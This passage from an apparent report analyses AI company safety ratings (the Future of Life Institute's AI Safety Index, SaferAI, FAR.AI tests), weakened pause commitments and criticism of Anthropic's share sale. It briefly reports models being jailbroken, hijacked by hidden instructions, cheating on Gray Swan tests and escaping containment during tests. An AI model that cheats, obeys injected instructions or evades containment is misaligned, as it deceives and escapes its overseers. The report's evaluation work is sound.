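OpenAI's overall score changed less than its grades in individual domains. Its Risk Assessment grade fell from a B to a C+, and its grades for governance and information sharing also fell, but gains in other domains nearly made up for this. Anthropic's Risk Assessment grade also fell from a B to a C+, although the Future of Life Institute used the same six indicators as before. Reviewers complained that no company had run human uplift trials (controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people do something harmful) on the flagship model the institute assessed.

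Some of the fall in Risk Assessment grades may therefore be real. The Future of Life Institute assesses only a company's current flagship model, so a grade can drop because the company tested that model less thoroughly than the previous one. Grades can also drop when reviewers become stricter about a gap they previously tolerated. In December, the institute had already criticised Anthropic for not running an uplift trial, while giving the company a B.

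### Noise near the bottom

DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year, although the company never published a safety framework. In December 2025 reviewers praised several practices that Chinese law requires, which may have raised the score. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law again in 2026, but the score still fell by more than half.

Governance grades fell for nearly all the weaker companies between the last two editions. xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek each went from a D to an F, and Alibaba went from a D+ to a D-. Four companies in two countries are unlikely to have all become worse governed in the same seven months. Reviewers may have become harsher about missing evidence, or the two reviewers who left may have been more generous.

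OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025, so reviewers graded the same two documents in December and again in July. This provides a small test of the panel's reliability. OpenAI got a C+ for Safety Frameworks both times, while xAI fell from a D+ to a D. Such small differences suggest that the panel is fairly consistent when it has a document to read. Its grades seem to vary more when a company publishes little.

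xAI's overall fall of 0.52 is about the same size as DeepSeek's swings, so the number alone would be weak evidence. But xAI also had the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, stopped answering the institute's survey and published no details of outside testing. Its grade for Information Sharing fell from a C to a D. So xAI probably did become less careful, or at least less open, though not necessarily by as much as its fall from fourth to seventh suggests.

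Meta's rise is easier to trust because its score went up in every edition, and for identifiable reasons. Since 2024 Meta has published a safety framework and then a fuller replacement, let outsiders test its flagship model, and answered the survey. Its score of 1.32 would have put it fourth in December, so its new rank does not depend on xAI's fall.

### What the companies promised about pausing

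Four companies have weakened their pause commitments since 2023, though not all at the same time. The table compares their promises and lists each company's Safety Frameworks grade in the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index.

| Company | Earlier promise | Newer position | Grade, December 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | Delay if needed, while it believes it has a significant lead | C+ to B- |
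| OpenAI | Deploy only models rated "medium" or below after safeguards | Halt development at the Critical threshold, but possibly adjust its requirements if a rival is less careful | C+ to C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Put deployment or development on hold | No promise to pause | C+ to C |
| Meta | Stop development at the Critical threshold | Continue development with safeguards | D+ to C- |

Anthropic's original promise was the broadest. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of precautions for increasingly dangerous models. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build a model but could not yet take the precautions for that model's level. The promise did not depend on what other companies were doing.

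Under version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic still promises to hold a model back where necessary, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The commitment therefore lapses if Anthropic decides that a rival has caught up. The institute considered Anthropic's Mythos the strongest model available in mid-2026, so the commitment may still have applied then.

Anthropic also separated the safeguards it will apply on its own from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. For example, enforcing its usage policy against its own employees, including the chief executive, is only a recommendation. When deciding whether to go ahead with a model, Anthropic may also consider marginal risk, which is the danger its models add to that already posed by competitors' models. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit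 Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve.

OpenAI made its change in April 2025, more than a year before the July 2026 edition criticised it. Under the earlier framework, OpenAI would deploy a model only if its danger rating was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. The newer framework still has an apparently firm rule that OpenAI must stop developing a model that reaches the Critical threshold until suitable safeguards exist. But OpenAI "may adjust its requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, show that the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

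Google DeepMind has weakened its commitment to pause in steps. In the first version of its framework, it wrote that it "would put on hold further deployment or development" if it lacked the right safeguards. In version 2.0, the response "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no such commitment. They still require an internal body to find a model's remaining risk acceptable before external release, but they don't commit Google DeepMind to stop developing the model.

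In April 2026, Meta changed its required response at the Critical threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the lower High threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Under Meta's definition, a model can be Critical because continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. The same update added loss of control to the risks Meta covers, but Meta no longer promises to stop development for any of them.

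### The case for and against pausing alone

Anthropic argues that the risk of a catastrophe depends on several developers, and that applying strong safeguards regardless of what competitors do could be counterproductive, because if a careful company falls behind, less careful ones will lead the field. Anthropic also hopes to raise standards elsewhere by setting an example, solving technical problems and lobbying, which it could presumably do better if it were a leading developer.

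The earlier example of four careful companies (0.1% risk a year each) and one careless one (5%) gives this argument some support. If one careful company shut down, the total risk would fall only from about 5.4% to 5.3%.

But Anthropic's old promise was for a different situation, in which it had a dangerous model and could not make it safe. Suppose that model raised Anthropic's own chance of causing a catastrophe to 5%. The total would be about 10%, and a pause by Anthropic alone would lower it to 5.3%. The old promise would have been most valuable in this case. It would lose that value only if pausing made other companies substantially more dangerous, for instance because they recruited Anthropic's researchers and rushed to take its customers.

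The review panel wants companies to honour their pause commitments whatever their competitors do, because it fears that conditional commitments will lead to a race to the bottom. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

Anthropic and OpenAI now support a collective pause rather than one company stopping alone. In June 2026 both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had also said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these proposals would take effect only if several well-resourced companies, including ones in the United States and China, stopped at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. The companies have not specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. Such an agreement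 could reduce risk far more than a single company's pause, but none is in force yet.

Anthropic explained its retreat at length, but when xAI and Google DeepMind weakened other promises in their frameworks, SaferAI found no clear justification. Those two companies still addressed mostly the same subjects, but they removed details that outsiders would need in order to check whether they had kept their promises.

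### Why Anthropic's framework grade rose

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ to a B-, even though one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat from its unconditional promise to pause had damaged safety frameworks throughout the industry. Meta's grade also rose. In December 2024, before Anthropic's retreat, its framework had earned only a D+.

The recent increase may have been only a few hundredths of a point, because a C+ covers scores from 2.3 up to 2.7, where a B- begins. The grade is also an average, so one reviewer's low mark may have had little effect if the others gave high marks.

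Anthropic now plans to hire an outsider about once a year to check whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. It has also committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months. If a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, at least one external reviewer must assess a much fuller version. The panel specifically credited the outside checks and the detail of Anthropic's thresholds and threat models.

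The structure of the Index probably helped as well, since none of the four indicators for Safety Frameworks is specifically about pausing. The institute put its comparison of old and new pause commitments in the evidence for another domain, Existential Safety. Reviewers could still take the retreat into account when grading frameworks, and at least one did, but they did not have to give it much weight. Anthropic's grade for Existential Safety also rose, from a D to a D+.

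Anthropic probably got some credit for obeying the law. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as well as the risks in its main policy. It defines a large-scale harm as, for example, more than 50 deaths from one incident or $1 billion in damage, nearly the same figures as in California's SB 53. These are the kind of numbers the panel had asked for in December, but Anthropic might have published the framework even if nobody had graded the company.

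A B- is therefore a defensible grade for the whole framework. Outsiders will be able to check more of what Anthropic does, even though it has promised less. However, the annual review will cover only whether the company followed its procedures, so Anthropic will pass if it follows its new rules correctly, even while continuing with a model that the old rules would have stopped.

### Who answers the survey

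Companies' participation in the survey is the clearest sign that they pay attention to the Index. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that there was little or no interest at first, and he took the later responses as evidence that the companies care. Anthropic and Google DeepMind completed the survey for the first time for the December 2025 edition. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five companies had taken part, which the institute presented as a win for transparency.

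Five of eight companies answered in December 2025 and five of nine in July 2026, when Meta joined and xAI dropped out. xAI had answered for both 2025 editions, and the institute does not explain why xAI stopped. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer either time.

Answering the survey takes staff time and may be somewhat embarrassing, but it does not require a company to change how it develops models, though it can lead to changes. In December, Anthropic shared details of its whistleblowing policy through the survey and promised to publish the policy soon. By July it had done so, and its governance grade had risen from a B- to a B. The Index may have encouraged the publication, although SB 53 had also just introduced new protections for employees who report dangers.

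### Which advice companies followed

The Future of Life Institute gives each company a list of recommendations. In December 2025, it asked Meta to complete the survey, improve its testing and clarify who makes decisions about safeguards. Meta followed some of this advice over the next seven months. It answered the survey and ran more internal and external tests. Under its new framework, a Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk decide whether a model needs more safeguards before release.

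Other companies did much less of what the institute asked. In December it advised Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their danger thresholds measurable, and in July it gave all three much the same advice. It asked Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba to publish safety frameworks and whistleblowing policies, and none did. xAI kept its August 2025 framework, which still does not identify who makes deployment decisions.

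Cost explains part of this pattern, because a measurable threshold could one day force a company to delay a profitable model, while answering a survey could not. But several companies have not published even a basic whistleblowing policy, which would cost them little. DeepSeek may have little reason to care what an American non-profit thinks of it, especially if its customers and regulators don't care.

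### Low marks and new frameworks

Meta, xAI and Zhipu all got an F for Safety Frameworks in December 2024. Meta and xAI later published frameworks, and by December 2025 each had a D+. The two companies may have been responding to their bad grades.

The Seoul commitments could explain the timing at least as well. All three companies had signed them, and they required a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, two months after the first edition of the Index. xAI published a draft that month and a fuller version in August. The fuller version came soon after the Index's July edition, but the EU had also just released its Code of Practice. Zhipu had the same F and the same deadline as the others but still has no framework, so neither the grade nor the deadline was enough by itself.

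The updates in 2026 are even harder to credit to the ratings. The institute itself notes that they came as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude towards advanced AI changed after a leadership reshuffle.

A good test of the ratings' effect would compare rated companies with similar unrated ones, but the Index covers nearly all the leading developers. Companies added later offer a weaker test. Alibaba's score fell slightly, from 0.98 to 0.87, in the second edition that included it, and DeepSeek's rose and fell without any clear change in its practices. Mistral received its first grade only in July 2026, so it has had little time to respond.

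### Rated companies in other industries

Researchers have had better opportunities to study the effects of ratings elsewhere. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) examined several hundred companies whose environmental records an agency had graded for investors. The agency began rating companies at different times, so the paper could compare those already rated with those not yet rated. Companies with poor initial ratings later improved their environmental performance more than the others. The difference came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and those with cheap ways to improve.

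AI developers might respond similarly. Meta started from an F and made several relatively easy improvements as new laws were arriving. But the environmental researchers could measure pollution, whereas most of the improvements in the AI Safety Index are in documents and disclosures, which are much easier to change than toxic emissions.

Better scores also do not always mean better results. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that after Los Angeles restaurants began displaying hygiene grades, inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the evidence and did not find that the grades had reduced illness. They thought a salmonella outbreak before restaurants displayed grades had distorted the earlier comparison.

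Nursing homes provide a clearer warning. In 2002 the American government began publishing some measures of nursing home quality but not others. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that homes improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. Staff have limited time, so more attention to one task can mean less for another.

The Index gives credit for running difficult hacking tests but not for containing them, and it does not grade how well a company protects its models from theft. A safety team with a fixed budget that wanted a good grade would have a reason to spend more on the tests and less on security. Nobody has shown that this has happened at an AI company.

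## Whether the ratings agree and whether documents show actual care

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rate five of the same companies. Both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. The two raters did not work entirely separately, and both rely heavily on what companies write about themselves, so where they agree, it is weaker evidence that the ratings reflect real differences between the companies.

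### The rank correlation

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The usual version, Spearman's, uses the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks.

| Company | SaferAI | Index, December 2025 | Difference squared | Index, July 2026 | Difference squared |
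|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 6 | | 2 |

For n companies, the correlation is 1 − 6 × total ÷ (n × (n² − 1)). With five companies, n × (n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7 with the December edition and 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 with the July edition.

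The correlation rose only because Meta overtook xAI in the Index. SaferAI's scores are the same in both calculations, so the rise does not mean that the two raters have come to agree. The lower figure is probably the fairer comparison, because Anthropic and Meta were still using the frameworks that SaferAI had scored when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the December edition on 8 November 2025. Both had replaced them by July.

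Five companies are also too few to prove much. They can finish in 120 different orders, and a random order would have a 5 in 120 chance (about 4%) of a correlation of at least 0.9 and a 14 in 120 chance (about 12%) of at least 0.7. Small changes in the scores would also change the correlations. If Google DeepMind had scored two points more with SaferAI, the correlations would be 0.9 and 1. If OpenAI had done so instead, they would be 0.6 and 0.8.

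### Why Google DeepMind and Meta change places

Google DeepMind is one point behind Meta in SaferAI's rating but 0.69 grade points ahead in the July Index. Much of its lead in the Index comes from subjects that SaferAI ignores, such as watermarking, benchmark results and research on controlling advanced AI.

But the raters also disagree about the frameworks. In December 2025 the institute's panel graded them on SaferAI's four dimensions and gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+.

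Different weights could put Google DeepMind above Meta in SaferAI's ratings. Google DeepMind scores 27% for risk treatment and Meta 20%, but Meta averages higher on the other three dimensions. Risk treatment counts for 25% of the total. If it counted for more than about 34%, and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would have the higher total.

But the weights cannot easily explain the size of the gap. Even on risk treatment alone, SaferAI scores Google DeepMind closer to Meta than to OpenAI, which has 38%. The panel gave Google DeepMind and OpenAI the same grade. The panel's reviewers must have read some of the same passages differently from SaferAI, or let their knowledge of Google DeepMind's other work influence them.

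Researchers have measured both effects in ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters for investors. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six ESG rating agencies across several hundred companies and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their scores. They attributed 56% of the disagreement to agencies measuring the same thing differently, 38% to agencies covering different subjects, and 6% to agencies weighting those subjects differently. They also found that an agency's overall view of a company affected its marks in particular categories. If AI ratings work similarly, agreeing on a checklist and a set of weights would not remove most of the disagreement about measurement.

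### Borrowed criteria and evidence

SaferAI and the Index agree partly because the Index relied on SaferAI's work. The Future of Life Institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied the evidence it had used for its own ratings. The panel did its own grading, but from material that SaferAI had selected.

The institute also used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' technical safety research, adding newer work and companies that the list had left out. The four sets of safety benchmarks it used also came from other organizations. If reviewers weight the indicators within each domain equally, SaferAI's indicators account for 1/6 of the overall grade, AI Lab Watch's list for 1/24 and the benchmarks for 2/27, or about 28% in total.

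This borrowing saves work, and SaferAI has studied frameworks more closely than a volunteer panel could. It also doesn't fully explain the agreement, because the five shared companies would keep the same order in July without the Safety Frameworks domain. But the raters read many of the same frameworks and model cards, so a company that overstates its practices can mislead all of them at once. Their agreement is therefore better evidence of reliability than of validity.

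### Comparing the ratings with model tests

Tests of models are a more independent check because the tester does not have to trust what the developer writes. FAR.AI's tests put the companies in an order close to that of the other ratings. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted jailbreaking, while Google DeepMind's was easy to jailbreak and xAI's was even easier. SaferAI's scores for risk treatment, which covers safeguards, put the four companies in a compatible order. If the scores were unrelated to the safeguards, the chance of this match would be 2 in 24, or about 8%. FAR.AI did not test a Meta model, so its results cannot settle the disagreement over Meta.

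The companies rank differently on other tests. OpenAI beat Anthropic in Gray Swan's test of cheating, and Google's best model resisted hidden instructions better than either company's models. One of Google's models cheated more often than xAI's.

Companies with better documents do not score higher on every test. In August, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5 a score of 93.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini 92.4, although Alibaba has a D- in the Index and OpenAI a C. F5 sells security products, and the comparison is unfair to OpenAI because Mini is one of its smaller models.

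### When documents and practice differ

A company's documents may be strong or weak, and so may its practice. There is at least a partial example of each combination.

| | Strong practice | Weak practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong documents** | Anthropic and OpenAI have SaferAI's best scores for risk treatment, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for their models | Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the company enforced a non-disparagement agreement |
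| **Weak documents** | Alibaba has no safety framework, but its models did better on safety benchmarks than the Index's panel expected | xAI has SaferAI's lowest score for risk treatment, and FAR.AI could jailbreak its model for $58 |

These examples are about particular practices, not whole companies. Anthropic and OpenAI protected their products well but failed to contain their models during tests in July 2026, so each company belongs in one cell for product protection and another for containment during tests.

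Alibaba is the least convincing example, because those benchmarks are easy. A better example would be a company that tested its models thoroughly but did not publish the results, though outsiders would rarely find out about one. They are more likely to hear of a company that breaks a published promise, because an employee may complain or a customer may notice. So the known examples do not show how common each combination of documents and actual care is.

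### The case for relying on documents

One reason to rate documents is that someone can enforce them. California can seek a fine if a company breaks its own framework, but the framework gives it no grounds to fine the company for dropping a good practice it never wrote down. Regulators and the public can therefore use a rating of written promises to see what they could hold the company to. However, the company chooses what to promise and can protect itself from fines by being vague, although SaferAI should at least mark it down for this.

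Companies that put promises in writing also commit themselves before they know how hard the promises will be to keep. They can agree on a danger threshold much more easily in advance than when a finished model has just crossed it and customers are waiting. But a company can rewrite a promise when it becomes inconvenient, as four have done with their pause commitments. Outsiders can at least compare the old and new versions, which they could not do with an unwritten policy. Even so, Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks may be more useful for companies' internal planning than for holding them to account, because the frameworks leave so many decisions to the companies.

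A company's silence about its safeguards can also be informative. A company with excellent safeguards has a reason to describe them, since customers and regulators would be impressed. Once it does, people will suspect that the companies still silent have worse safeguards. The best of those companies then has a reason to publish as well, and the process repeats. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, only the company with the worst safeguards would stay silent.

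Inferring carelessness from a company's silence works less well when careful companies have other reasons not to publish. Suppose half of all companies are careful, and 80% of the careful ones publish a framework but only 30% of the careless ones do. A silent company then has a 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.35) = 22% chance of being careful. If only 40% of careful companies publish in another country because regulators there don't expect it, and 30% of careless ones still do, that chance rises to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.35) = 46%. This is close to the 50% for all companies, so silence there is very weak evidence of carelessness.

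### The case against

A company's lawyers may remove a promise that its engineers intend to keep, for fear of a lawsuit. The document then makes the company's practices look worse than they are. But large American developers face the same state laws, so legal caution should affect comparisons between them less than it affects their absolute scores. Legal risk can also make a company disclose more, because hiding a serious risk from investors may lead to lawsuits. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors there was "no assurance" its safeguards would prove adequate.

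Safety documents are also good publicity, so even a careless company has a reason to write impressive ones. The Future of Life Institute concluded that commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", because the companies' reassuring messages did not match their commercial conduct and lobbying. This finding is awkward for the Index, which relies heavily on published material. But specific promises are harder to fake than general ones. If a company promises to publish test results at launch, anyone can check on launch day whether it did. Raters could reduce this problem by giving more credit for promises that outsiders can check.

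SaferAI's results give little support to the idea that large companies have an advantage because they have more staff to write detailed policies. Microsoft and Amazon could afford more policy writers than Anthropic, yet each scored 18% against Anthropic's 34%. Lack of staff may be a better excuse for small developers such as Magic, but a company that can pay to train a frontier model can probably afford a few people to explain how it will keep the model safe.

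A more serious problem is that Chinese companies' silence may reflect local custom, as in the second calculation above. The institute's summaries of Chinese law also cannot show what a company has told its regulator in private. But custom does not excuse Z.ai for breaking its Seoul promise to publish a framework, and Chinese custom cannot explain the same failure at Mistral, which operates under EU law.

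None of these replies addresses safety culture, which the institute accepts its Index may undervalue. With better documents, OpenAI's staff might have known how to respond to the June warning, but a rater could not have judged from those documents whether the staff would follow them.

For these reasons, poor documents are stronger evidence against a company than good documents are in its favour, at least where companies know that the public expects them to publish. A company that promised a basic policy and has not written one has failed at something easy, while a company that has written a good policy may not follow it when that is expensive.

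### Developers that nobody rates

Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, does not appear in SaferAI's rating, the AI Safety Index, Stanford's transparency index or AI Lab Watch. But in a coding test of 17 models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 succeeded in 90% of its runs, level with Claude Fable 5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (84%) and xAI's Grok 4.6 (83%). The open-source software project Ruby on Rails (2026) published the results in September. One coding test cannot show that Kimi is as dangerous as those models, but it is enough to make Moonshot worth rating.

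The raters' selection rules help explain the gap. A company can avoid a low score from SaferAI by never publishing a framework. The Future of Life Institute chose its companies using a leaderboard from 11 April 2026, but also tries to keep companies from one edition to the next so that it can track them. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time. This practice can leave less room for newcomers in a field where the leading models change every few months.

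Because of these gaps, the ratings cannot show which developer is least careful. Each rating covers a different set of companies, so last place depends on which ones are included. Cohere is last in SaferAI's rating, Mistral is last in the July Index, and xAI and Midjourney share last place in Stanford's. Unlike Mistral and DeepSeek, Cohere has published a framework, so it probably came last only because SaferAI did not rate the other two.

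The evidence better supports the narrower claim that xAI has the weakest recent record among the five companies that both SaferAI and the Index rate. It is last in SaferAI's rating and in the July Index, and its model was the cheapest to jailbreak of the four that FAR.AI tested. It is unknown whether Moonshot is more or less careful than xAI. Gray Swan found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro easy to hijack with hidden instructions, but this result does not show how Moonshot decides whether a model is safe to release.

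This is a serious gap for catastrophic risk, because one careless developer can account for most of the danger. Testers can fill it better than raters who need documents, because they can include a company without its cooperation as long as they can use its models.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised the statement and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

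Some signatories want AI development to stop, and others want it to go faster. Several had close ties to the ratings that Anthropic leads. The Future of Life Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, signed. So did David Krueger, who sits on the Index's panel, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who left the panel after the December edition.

They could sign the statement and publish an Index that ranks Anthropic first without contradicting themselves. Anthropic's C+ is the best of nine grades, but it includes a D+ for Existential Safety, the domain that covers superintelligent AI. The writer Mowshowitz (2026) had likewise argued in October, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

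Anthropic has mostly defended itself by comparing itself with other companies. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that when a researcher resigned in September and accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", the company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". FAR.AI's results support that claim. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), published ten days after the November statement, quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. Even if Anthropic's safeguards are the best in the industry, they may not be good enough for the models it is building.

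Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This could be true even if Anthropic is the most careful developer. If it took half as much risk with each dangerous model as a rival does but built three times as many such models, it would still create one and a half times as much risk. The ratings measure how carefully a company behaves, not how dangerous its models are.

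The dispute is also partly about facts. The signatories wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic did weaken its pause commitment, but "quietly" is unfair, because it published a long explanation. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The evidence on this seems mixed. Mowshowitz thought a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but objected to how much state law it would have overridden.

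On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. This unconditional promise is firmer than Anthropic's written framework, which makes delays depend on having a significant lead.

Anthropic's structure may not settle the matter either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but the seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to override the trust in a dispute over delaying a model. Anthropic's B for governance in the Index predates the share sale, so it does not reflect the new pressure from public investors.
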